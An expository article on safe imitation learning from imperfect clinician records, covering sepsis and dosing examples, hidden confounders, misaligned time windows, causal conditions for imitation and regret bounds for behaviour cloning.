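# Safe imitation learning from imperfect expert demonstrations

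## The problem: learning to treat patients without experimenting on them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of experts at work. In medicine, the experts are clinicians, the recordings are health records, and the task is to recommend a treatment. Clinicians differ from one another and sometimes choose badly, so a program that copies them faithfully also copies their mistakes. Programs usually discover better actions by trying many and seeing which ones work, but they may not experiment freely on patients. The goal of safe imitation learning from imperfect demonstrations is to get good recommendations from these records without harming anyone.

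### Treatment as a series of decisions

A physician treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide whether and when to start antibiotics, intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, and then keep adjusting them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that each choice affects both the patient's health and the treatments available later. A one-off prediction, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, does not itself have these effects.

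Researchers describe problems of this kind with a small vocabulary. The *state* is what the record holds about the patient at the moment of a decision: vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, the treatment so far. The *action* is the treatment that the clinician or the program then chooses. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened next. Wang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation*, who built a system that recommends drugs in intensive care, award 15 points if the patient survives, minus 15 if the patient dies, and nothing at the steps in between. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of decisions in one course of treatment. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state $s$, the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$. The value of a policy is the total reward that it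 brings on average:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]$$

What a program learns depends heavily on its reward. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a program rewarded only for blood pressure could learn to overdose patients with vasopressors. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early.

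A *demonstration* is a record of one patient's sequence of states and the treatment a clinician chose in each. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) use many demonstrations to estimate the *clinicians' policy*, which is the probability of each treatment in each state under current practice. This policy is an average that any single doctor need not follow. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Smart Imitator* that similar patients get different treatment partly because clinicians differ in expertise and hospitals differ in their guidelines.

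### One state and four doses

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who were in the same clinical state. Each received one of three doses of a drug, and the only outcome of interest is survival. A fourth, very high dose exists, but no clinician in the records gave it.

| Dose | Patients | Survived | Survival rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 240 | 80% | about 75% to 84% |
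| Medium | 680 | 578 | 85% | about 82% to 88% |
| High | 20 | 18 | 90% | about 68% to 99% |
| Very high | 0 | none | unknown | none |
| All | 1,000 | 836 | 83.6% | |

In this state, the clinicians give the low dose with probability 0.30, the medium dose with probability 0.68 and the high dose with probability 0.02. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the value of this policy is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.68 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.836.

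The high dose has the highest raw survival rate, but that rate comes from only 20 patients, and the interval around it runs from far below the low dose's rate to nearly perfect survival. Two more deaths would have brought it down to 80%, level with the low dose. Even if the high dose had the same true survival rate as the medium dose, 18 or more of 20 patients would survive about 40% of the time. A program that picks the dose with the highest raw rate would therefore move every patient to the one with the least evidence.

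A state-action pair has *support* if it occurs in the records often enough to learn from. The low and medium doses have support, the high dose has barely any, and the very high dose has none. A bigger database does not necessarily help, because, as Zhao observes, millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

### Copying clinicians and searching for something better

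In *behaviour cloning*, a developer uses the records to fit a model that predicts the clinician's action from the state, much as one would fit a model that predicts a diagnosis from an image. The method needs no reward and does not use data on whether the patient survived. The resulting policy is called the *clone*. In the dosing example, a perfect clone gives the three recorded doses with probabilities 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02, and if nothing else differs, 83.6% of its patients survive.

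*Reinforcement learning* looks for the policy with the highest value. In its ordinary form, the program acts, observes the reward, adjusts its policy and repeats this, often over a very large number of rounds. It has to try some actions with uncertain results to learn about them, which is called *exploration*. A common method is to usually take the action that currently looks best, but take a random action with some small probability. If that probability is 10% and the program chooses among the four doses in the table, at least one patient in 40 would, on average, receive the very high dose, however badly earlier patients had fared on it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as blind to the risk of the actions they try.

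That is tolerable in a video game, but Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) object in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that in clinical medicine it would expose patients to risks that only a formal trial could justify. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) similarly write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that safety "largely precludes any possibility of online exploration". Randomised trials that compare whole sequences of treatments exist, but Perera and colleagues describe them as costly, complex and ethically difficult.

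The remaining option is *offline reinforcement learning*, which searches for a better policy in a fixed set of records and tries no new actions. The AI Clinician, a system for sepsis, learned its recommendations this way. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that behaviour cloning needs an expert worth copying, whereas offline reinforcement learning can use anyone's records so long as they include rewards. A program can use the rewards to separate good recorded behaviour from bad, and according to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this alone can yield a better policy than the one that produced the data.

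A learned policy is hard to check. Zhao warns that it may recommend rare actions where the data are thinnest, which in the example means the high dose. Few developers have tested their policies on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three had evaluated their models in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

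### What "safety but not optimality" would have to mean

In *Recommending safe actions by learning from sub-optimal demonstrations*, a paper on rehabilitation plans, Boecking and Philipp (2020) wrote, "Imitating the decisions of physicians can guarantee safety but not optimality." They proposed training the imitating policy more heavily on dangerous states, and tried the idea on a car-racing game. Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues had written that matching doctors' prescriptions "guarantees a standard and safe performance", while reinforcement learning without doctors' supervision may choose drugs that carry a high risk. Both groups use the guarantee to motivate a method, but neither derives it. Whether it holds depends first of all on what "safe" means.

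García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect safety constraints, during learning, use, or both. For a policy that imitates physicians, "safe" could therefore mean at least three different things.

On the mildest of them, a policy is safe if its patients do no worse on average than the clinicians' patients. Offline reinforcement learning has an exact version of this requirement under the name of safe policy improvement. As *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states it, in slightly different notation, a new policy $\pi$ must satisfy

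$$\Pr\big(V(\pi) \geq V(\pi_B) - \zeta\big) > 1 - \delta$$

where $\pi_B$ is the policy behind the records, here the clinicians' policy, $\zeta$ is the loss one is prepared to accept, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the records mislead. With $\zeta$ at one percentage point and $\delta$ at 5%, a dosing policy would have to reach a survival rate of at least 82.6%, with a probability above 95%. A perfect clone passes, since its value is the clinicians' own 83.6%, one percentage point above the bar.

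Safety can also mean the absence of rare disasters that clinicians would avoid, which is close to what a physician usually means by calling a colleague safe. Averages can hide such disasters. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Matthias Heger in which one policy earns 311 points on average and another earns 310, excluding a small later reward that both collect. The first can fall as low as 44, while the second never drops below 310. A learner that maximises the average chooses the first. Similarly, a clone could match the clinicians' survival rate and yet, once in ten thousand patients, recommend a dose that any clinician would have refused. Zhao doubts that limits on average harm are enough where a single violation is severe, and suggests that guardrails on individual actions and the authority of a clinician may be necessary. One can also limit the average harm among, say, the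 worst 5% of cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk.

Finally, safety may mean keeping harm within a fixed limit, whatever clinicians do. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give medical examples of such limits: a maximum dose at every step, a cap on the probability of death or another critical failure, and a ceiling on the expected total of adverse effects. Clinicians themselves may exceed a limit of this kind. If a hospital allowed at most 15% of the patients in the dosing example to die, the clinicians' policy, at 16.4%, would break the rule, and so would a perfect copy of that policy. Boecking and Philipp avoid this problem by setting the limit at the highest level of danger reached in the expert demonstrations. The experts then meet the limit by definition, but one very dangerous case is enough to make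 it lax.

So just calling a clone safe is hardly informative. Zhao makes the same complaint about the label "safe RL", and asks researchers to state which failure they control, over what period, and who has the authority to step in.

"Optimal" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the best action that clinicians in the records took or the best action possible. In the example, the best recorded dose is the high one if judged by its raw rate, or the medium one if solid evidence is required. The best possible dose might be the very high one, but these 1,000 records alone cannot show whether it would save 95% of patients or 40%. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes this as a drawback of all offline learning, because the best achievable result can be considerably worse than the true optimum when the data don't cover the situations that good behaviour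 leads to.

Boecking and Philipp rightly claim only that imitation does not *guarantee* optimality. A clone can still be optimal, since it would give the best dose if every clinician did. Many imitation methods assume that the experts they copy act optimally, but Perera and colleagues object that experts in healthcare often do not. Wang and colleagues go further and doubt that the medical literature settles what a good treatment strategy is.

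### Four premises behind the safety half

On any of the readings above, we need four premises to conclude that the program is safe because it imitates physicians. Any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

1. *The clinicians are safe.* Boecking and Philipp assume this outright, since their method learns from demonstrations that are suboptimal but safe. Gottesman and colleagues are less trusting and warn that artificial intelligence, if developers use it improperly, can "replicate bad practices rather than improve them". Good outcomes do not certify the decisions that preceded them, either. Perera and colleagues point out that the treatment of a patient who recovered can still include poor choices.

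2. *The records show what the clinicians saw.* Suppose that physicians kept the high dose for patients who looked sturdy at the bedside, and that no field in the record captures the impression. Sturdiness is then a hidden *confounder*, something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome and is missing from the data, and the 90% survival rate may owe more to the patients than to the dose. Gottesman and colleagues give a real pattern of the opposite kind: severely ill sepsis patients may receive fluids earlier and still do worse, so that a careless analysis blames the fluids. A clone suffers from the gap even though it never looks at outcomes. It would give the high dose to 2% of patients in this state, sturdy or frail, and so would copy how often clinicians chose the dose without copying their reason for it.

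3. *The clone matches the clinicians.* A model that a developer fits to a finite set of records makes errors, and they are likeliest where the records are few. A clone that put 1% of its probability on the very high dose would agree with the clinicians' policy almost perfectly by most measures. It would also give ten patients in every thousand a treatment that nobody in the records had tried.

4. *The clone stays in situations that the clinicians met.* Every action helps to determine the next state. One odd dose can leave a patient in a condition that the clinicians' own patients seldom or never reached, where the clone has no example to follow and is likelier to err again. The number of decisions matters a good deal here. A clone that departs from what clinicians would do in only 1% of decisions, independently each time, has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in a course of 50.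 The dosing table cannot show this kind of failure, because it stops after a single decision.

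## Turning medical records into demonstrations

A hospital database holds time-stamped entries, such as a blood pressure at 09:00, a drip started at 09:15, and a laboratory result that came back an hour after the blood sample. To turn these entries into demonstrations before fitting a clone, a developer has to decide which ones describe the patient, which count as treatment, and which description each treatment was based on. A bad decision violates the assumption that the records show what the clinicians saw, even if the hospital recorded everything.

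### States, actions and windows

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, process medical records in a way that is typical of the field. They take adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, and follow each patient from at most 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to at most 52 hours after it. Each observation consists of 38 numbers, of which 33 change over time, like vital signs and laboratory results, and 5 describe the patient or the setting and stay fixed. The latest numbers alone are not enough to judge a patient's condition, because a patient whose blood pressure is falling can have the same reading as one who is recovering. Sun and Tang therefore train a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, to compress all observations and treatments so far into a shorter list of numbers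 that serves as the state.

The action combines the total volume of intravenous fluid with the highest dose of vasopressor. Sun and Tang divide each into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The fluid levels over four hours are none, under 500 ml, 500 to 1,000 ml, 1,000 to 2,000 ml, and 2,000 ml or more. The top level includes both two litres and five litres, so a clinician who receives it as a recommendation still has to choose the dose, and nobody can check the recommendation against a maximum. *Position* (2024), a critical assessment of the field, points out that some sepsis studies avoid this by treating the dose as continuous. Other treatments come in natural categories. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, sorts the discharge prescriptions of stroke patients into six drug combinations, the most common of which occurs 35 times as often as the rarest.

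Developers usually also cut the timeline into windows of equal length and treat each as one decision. In the review by Frost and colleagues, 43 of the 50 studies resampled their data to regular intervals. Ten of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour windows, the length that the AI Clinician made popular.

Window length determines the horizon, or the number of decisions in a stay. An 80-hour stay contains 20 decisions with four-hour windows and 80 with one-hour windows. Shorter windows give a cloned policy more chances to err, but longer ones hide changes within them. For example, a dangerously low glucose of 3 mmol/L and a later reading of 9 average to a healthy 6. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, using scores estimated from old records. The ranking changed with the learning method, but one- and two-hour windows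 gave the best and most stable results overall, in a set-up that kept the estimate of the clinicians' policy fixed.

### How a summary can contain the future

Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 54 at 09:00, and a physician starts a vasopressor at 09:15. The pressure rises to 70 at 10:00 and 74 at 11:00. A developer who uses four-hour windows now does the following:

1. Average the three readings between 08:00 and 12:00, which gives 66.
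2. Take the highest vasopressor dose between 08:00 and 12:00 as the action.
3. Pair the two, as if the physician had seen a pressure of 66 and responded with the drug.

The physician made the decision after seeing a reading of 54. Two of the three readings in the average were taken after the drug was given and partly reflect its effect. The average wasn't available until noon, almost three hours after the decision. A clone trained on such pairs learns to infer from a summary which treatment the patient has just had. In use, however, it receives the summary at noon and has to choose a treatment for the hours ahead. It will tend to continue whatever treatment is already running, and may miss a patient who has just begun to need the drug.

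*Off by a beat* (2026), by Tang, Yao and colleagues, checks about a decade of sepsis research for this error. According to Emory University, where Tang works, the researchers found it in 80% of the papers they examined, including their own earlier work. A system trained this way would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Shifting the actions by one step corrects the error, so that the summary for 08:00 to 12:00 is paired with the treatment from 12:00 to 16:00. In simulations based on clinical data, policies learned from misaligned records left mortality unchanged, while policies learned after the shift lowered it by 8–10%. Testing on data with the same misalignment does not reveal the error, because policies that repeat it score well.

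The shift creates a problem of its own, and Frost and colleagues measured how often it arises. They took 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the same database, and looked for cases in which a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin, or a low reading preceded a decrease. In the more than 41,000 such pairs they found, clinicians responded after a median of 14 minutes to high readings and 8 minutes to low ones. In over 70% of the pairs, the reading and the response fell into the same window. When the reading was high, the shift then matches the insulin increase with the previous window's glucose, which may have been normal, and makes the high reading appear to follow the increase.

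The share is so large because the windows are long compared with the response time. If a reading is equally likely to come at any point in a one-hour window, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same window about 77% of the time. For a four-hour window, the figure is about 94%. The problem is therefore worse with longer windows, and it should be smaller for treatments that clinicians adjust more slowly.

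### A trial on virtual patients

Frost and colleagues then tested how windows affect a policy in use. They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that can replace animal studies before human trials, with 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test. A reinforcement learning program acted as the clinician, changing the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. The researchers used a version that reached only 70–80% of its best performance so that the records would show competent but imperfect care.

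They made four training sets from these records. One kept the original decision times, one treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, and the other two used two-hour and four-hour windows. They trained a clone and two offline reinforcement learning methods on each set. The two methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, search for better actions while staying close to the recorded ones.

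With the original times, the two offline methods clearly beat the simulated clinician. With two-hour windows, neither did. With four-hour windows, all three methods fell below the clinician, and scores were up to 60% lower than with the original times. Although the clone learned from a competent clinician, nearly every run ended early when it was trained on windowed records, because the virtual patient's glucose went outside survivable bounds, dropping below 0.6 mmol/L or rising above 33.3. The target range was 3.9 to 10.

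Dividing the records into shorter time steps did not solve the problem either. With 10-minute steps, only implicit Q-learning improved on the clinician, and only modestly. A two-hour infusion becomes twelve decisions, and Frost and colleagues suspect that the extra decisions gave errors more chances to accumulate.

Evaluating the policies only on the old records would have missed most of this. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate a policy's results without running it. On windowed data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its estimates for the two offline methods were reasonably accurate on the original and the 10-minute data.

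All the windowed sets in this trial took their observations from the window before the action, as Tang and colleagues recommend, but the losses still occurred. This shift removes readings taken after the treatment, but it also removes the reading that prompted the treatment. The trial had no unshifted windows for comparison, so we cannot tell whether including the later readings or omitting the prompting one is worse for insulin. Tang's simulations suggest that the shift is well worth making in sepsis. The simulator's decision times were also independent of the patient's condition, whereas real clinicians come sooner to a patient who deteriorates.

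The better remedy is to drop the windows and keep the real decision times. For a clone, a developer can pair each decision with the readings available at that moment. Offline reinforcement learning also needs to know how long each decision lasted, and Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, develop methods for this. In the version that Frost and colleagues used, the estimated value of a decision is

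$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward collected until the next decision, $\Delta t$ is the time until then, $V(s')$ is the value of the state the patient has reached, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Only one of the 50 studies in their review modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

Medical records are harder to turn into demonstrations than simulator data. Staff may enter a treatment late, and a physician who examines a patient and decides not to change the treatment may leave no entry. A developer who keeps only the recorded changes would teach the clone that clinicians always change the treatment.

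### A severity sign that nobody recorded

Perfect timing does not help if the reason for a treatment never reached the chart. In the dosing example, the medium dose had a higher survival rate than the low one. Suppose that the clinicians could see which patients looked frail, that they often spared those patients the stronger dose, and that the record has no field for frailty. The same patients might then divide like this:

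| Appearance at the bedside | Low dose | Medium dose |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 150 of 200 survived (75%) | 56 of 80 survived (70%) |
| Sturdy | 90 of 100 survived (90%) | 522 of 600 survived (87%) |
| All, as recorded | 240 of 300 survived (80%) | 578 of 680 survived (85%) |

The low dose does better in both groups. It looks worse overall only because two thirds of the patients who received it were frail, compared with about one in eight on the medium dose.

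Suppose that frailty is the only hidden confounder and that the rates are exact. A program that searches the records for the better of these two doses would give everyone the medium one and predict that 85% would survive, but only 82.1% of these 980 patients would. The clinicians achieved 83.5%, so more patients would die under the program's choice than under theirs. If everyone had received the low dose, 85.7% would have survived. A larger database would not correct the error, because it would only make the estimates behind the wrong ranking more precise.

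The clone does almost as well as the clinicians, with 83.2% of its patients surviving. It gives the two doses in the same proportions as they did but without regard to frailty, so it loses the benefit of matching the dose to the patient. That benefit was small because the low dose was better for everyone.

Rhee found a related fault in real data on 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals. An offline policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0069 on a reward based mainly on disability after three months, and by 0.0101 when the reward also penalized early deterioration. For comparison, one grade on the disability scale is worth about 0.17. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information that preceded treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The advantage shrank to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. Over one year,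 the same adjustment turned an advantage of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

The registry recorded severity in detail, so it was not a hidden confounder. Severity misled the evaluation because the reward mostly measured how ill the patients were on arrival. The policy did well on a standard test of sensitivity to hidden confounders because that test does not cover the reward. Rhee's result undermines the claimed improvement, but it does not prove that the drugs are interchangeable, because the adjustment may also subtract some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's own estimate.

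### When a clone can succeed despite a hidden cause

The clone performed reasonably well in the dosing example because the best dose did not depend on the hidden information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which the best action does. A program learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The drivers adjust their speed partly to the tail light of the car in front, which the footage does not show. In the example, the right action depends on the light, and the drivers always choose correctly. A perfect clone chooses correctly only half the time, no better than chance. The medical equivalent would be two drugs that each help a different half of the patients, with clinicians choosing between them based on an unrecorded bedside sign.

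Zhang and colleagues work out exactly when imitation remains possible. They draw a causal diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Let $X$ be the treatment and $Y$ the outcome. Now delete the arrows that lead out of $X$. The treatment can no longer affect the outcome in this altered diagram, written $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$, so any link that remains between the two must come from elsewhere, such as a common cause. Imitation is possible if and only if there is some set $Z$ of recorded variables, which the treatment itself does not affect, that blocks every remaining link:

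$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)_{\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}}$$

The symbol $\perp$ means that $X$ and $Y$ are independent once $Z$ is known. The imitating policy is then $\pi(x \mid z) = P(x \mid z)$, which is ordinary behaviour cloning with $Z$ as its only input. "Possible" here means that the policy must reproduce the experts' distribution of outcomes in every world that fits the diagram.

Hidden causes of treatment are therefore not always a problem. Physicians may prescribe differently because they trained at different schools, but a clone can ignore this if their training affects patients only through the prescription. Frailty is different because it affects both the dose and survival. Plain cloning avoids this problem when the program sees everything that guided the expert and no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome.

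If no suitable $Z$ exists, a developer can sometimes use the actual numbers in the records instead. Suppose a drug affects survival only through blood pressure, and the records allow an estimate of the drug's effect on pressure. The developer can then look for a policy that produces the same distribution of blood pressures as the clinicians did, which will also produce the same survival rate. But such a policy need not make the same choices as the clinicians. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the experts vary their action and succeed 82% of the time, and a policy that always takes the same action also succeeds 82% of the time. Matching the clinicians in this way meets the weakest definition of safety, equal results on average, but different patients may be harmed.

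Another approach uses an *instrumental variable*, something that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment. The physician on duty might qualify if patients do not choose their physician and the physicians differ only in what they prescribe. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for finding a valid instrument in the data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) addresses the setting in which the expert sees part of what the records omit. Shao's policies use the history of a case to infer some of what the expert knew. That could work for frailty if frail patients had responded differently to earlier doses. Shao tested the method on simulated ticket pricing and robot control, not on patients.

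A course of treatment is harder to imitate than a single decision. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to a series of actions and proves that imitation is impossible if no choice of inputs satisfies it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the second action cannot make up for a mistake in the first, because the hidden information that would reveal the mistake is still missing.

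All of these results require a correct diagram. A developer generally cannot tell from the records alone whether some unrecorded sign influenced both treatment and survival, and so has to ask the clinicians how they chose treatments.

### Inputs that make a clone worse

When there are hidden confounders, giving the clone every field in the database can make it a worse imitator. Zhang and colleagues found this when they added one more recorded variable, the braking of a car to the left, to their motorway example. A clone that left this variable out reproduced the drivers' results almost perfectly, at a distance of 0.0018 from the true distribution, compared with 0.2937 for a clone that used every recorded variable.

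de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied a common form of the problem. They describe a program that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, nobody has braked yet, so the light stays off and the car does not stop. With the dashboard covered, the same program would have had to attend to the pedestrian.

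In intensive care, a central line (a catheter in a large vein) could mislead a clone in the same way as the brake light. Clinicians often insert one because they have decided to give vasopressors. A clone given the line as an input can therefore predict vasopressor use accurately, yet fail to recommend the drug for a patient who needs it but has no line. A misaligned time window that includes blood pressure measured after the drug was given causes the same problem.

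The usual test of a clone, how well it predicts actions in records it has not seen, can point the wrong way here. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in a simple car-control task, a simulated hopping robot and several video games. The clones predicted the expert almost without error but earned less reward, or needed many more demonstrations to catch up. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Dequan Wang's group obtained in a realistic driving game:

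| Input to the driving clone | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

The clone with the history predicted better but crashed nearly twice as often. This is a problem for medicine, where the state needs history to show whether the patient is improving. Sun and Tang's compressed state includes all earlier treatments. Because drips often run unchanged for hours, a clone could score well on it just by repeating the last dose.

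De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by trial. Tens of practice runs were enough on the two simpler tasks, but with patients each run would be an experiment. Asking the expert about selected states also helped on those tasks, though not in the video games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals specifically with clones that repeat the previous action. Its method needs only the recorded demonstrations, so it is the more practical of the two for a hospital.

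The most recent work combines hidden causes with long tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates robots in mazes with an unseen wind and a misleading compass. Imitators that used every input almost never reached the goal. A clone restricted to causally suitable inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that took about 300 steps, but 71.2% at about 700 steps and 30.8% on a task of more than 1,000. Choosing the right inputs did not stop small errors from accumulating. The paper's two new methods averaged 90% of the expert's success rate, but they learn partly from their own attempts, and a hospital could not permit such attempts.

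### Which faults reach a clone

A policy cloned from clinicians is trained without outcome data, so faults that distort only the link between treatment and outcome do not affect it. Examples are a reward that mostly measures severity and a hidden confounder like the one in the dosing table, where clinicians gained little from what they saw. Either fault can make a policy trained to improve on the clinicians perform worse than they do.

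Faults that distort the link between a patient's state and the treatment given harm the clone directly. These include misaligned time windows, windows that separate a decision from the reading that prompted it, inputs that are consequences of the decision, and hidden signs that clinicians used to good effect. The resulting treatment can be dangerous. In a paper for the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao found that a treatment model called MedDT lowered vasopressors as lactate rose, contrary to resuscitation guidelines. Lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Records of dying patients who had been moved to comfort care would contain this pattern, and a clone that could not distinguish those patients from the ones clinicians were still trying to save would apply it to both.

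Policies meant to improve on clinicians' decisions usually inherit these faults too, because many of them start from a clone. Sun and Tang, for instance, use a clone to rule out actions that clinicians rarely took and to estimate how well the finished policy would perform. If the clone is wrong about what clinicians did, this safety limit can rule out or allow the wrong actions.

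## What a clone of the clinicians is guaranteed to do

Suppose the records pair each treatment with what the clinician knew at the time, and no unrecorded sign influenced both treatment and outcome. A clone can still do worse than the clinicians, because the developer has data from a limited number of patients and must choose a family of models to fit. Theorists have proved limits on how much worse it can do. These limits give the claim that imitation guarantees safety a precise meaning, but they are weak for rare disasters.

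### The cloning objective

Take the records of $n$ courses of treatment with $H$ decisions each, where $s_h^i$ is the state of patient $i$ at decision $h$ and $a_h^i$ is the treatment that the clinician chose. From a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the developer picks the one with the lowest *logarithmic loss*:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}$$

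Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse this form of behaviour cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and describe it as ubiquitous in practice. The loss is small where a candidate gives the clinician's choice a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Minimising the loss means choosing the candidate under which the recorded treatments were most probable.

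A developer could instead count how often the clone's choice differs from the clinician's. In the dosing example, a policy that always gives the medium dose would differ for 32% of patients. A perfect clone, which varies its doses as the clinicians did, would differ for about 45%, so the always-medium policy scores better even though it erases this variation. Logarithmic loss is infinite for the always-medium policy, because 320 patients received another dose, and lowest for the perfect clone, at about 0.70 per patient. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that minimising this loss reproduces the expert's recorded proportions in every state, provided the list of states is finite and the policy is unrestricted.

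### How small errors could grow

The classical worry about cloning is that a clone's *regret*, the reward it loses relative to the expert, can grow with the square of the horizon, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and that the clone takes a different one with probability $\varepsilon$ at each decision. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first mistake and loses the reward of that step and every later one. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $H-t+1$ steps, so the average loss is

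$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\ \le\ H^2\varepsilon$$

A 72-hour stay divided into four-hour windows has 18 decisions. With an error rate of 1% per decision, 16.5% of stays contain at least one departure from the expert. A clone that never recovers from an error loses about 1.6 of the 18 decisions on average, while one that recovers immediately loses 0.18. With one-hour windows, the same stay has 72 decisions, and at the same error rate a clone that never recovers would lose about 21 of them, or 29% of the stay instead of 9%. The error rate could be below 1% with the shorter windows, though, since unchanged doses are easy to predict.

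Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that no bound better than $H^2\varepsilon$ holds in general, because the loss on some tasks does grow at this rate. They use this limit to motivate DAgger, a method in which the expert also labels states that the learner reaches by itself.

However, the bound takes the error rate as given and does not show what it will be after a clone has trained on a certain number of patients. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that on Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth, behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single demonstration.

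### When the horizon drops out

Foster and colleagues start from the number of recorded courses instead. They assume that the courses are independent and come from one policy, that the total reward of a course lies between 0 and some number $R$, and that the set of candidates contains the expert's true policy (*realizability*). None of these assumptions limits how bad the expert can be.

Their analysis compares whole courses of treatment. Let $P(o)$ be the probability of a particular course $o$, with all its states and actions, under the clinicians, and $Q(o)$ its probability under the clone. The squared Hellinger distance between the two is

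$$D^2=\sum_{o}\left(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2$$

In this definition, which lacks the factor of ½ that some textbooks include, it runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies that have no course in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a clone fitted by logarithmic loss satisfies

$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. The horizon does not appear. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the clone's regret is at most $4R\,D^2$, which does not contain the horizon either.

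The table gives the resulting regret bounds, omitting constants and, in the last column, logarithmic factors. $L$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, and $L_1$ is that logarithm for a single step.

| Reward | Consistent expert, one rule for all steps | Consistent expert, separate rule for each step | Varying expert, one rule for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at most $R$ | $RL/n$ | $HRL_1/n$ | $R\sqrt{L/n}$ |
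| Up to 1 at every step | $HL/n$ | $H^2L_1/n$ | $H\sqrt{L/n}$ |

If the only reward is a single point for survival, the top row applies with $R=1$. The old quadratic growth remains only when every step has a reward and the policy needs a separate rule for each step.

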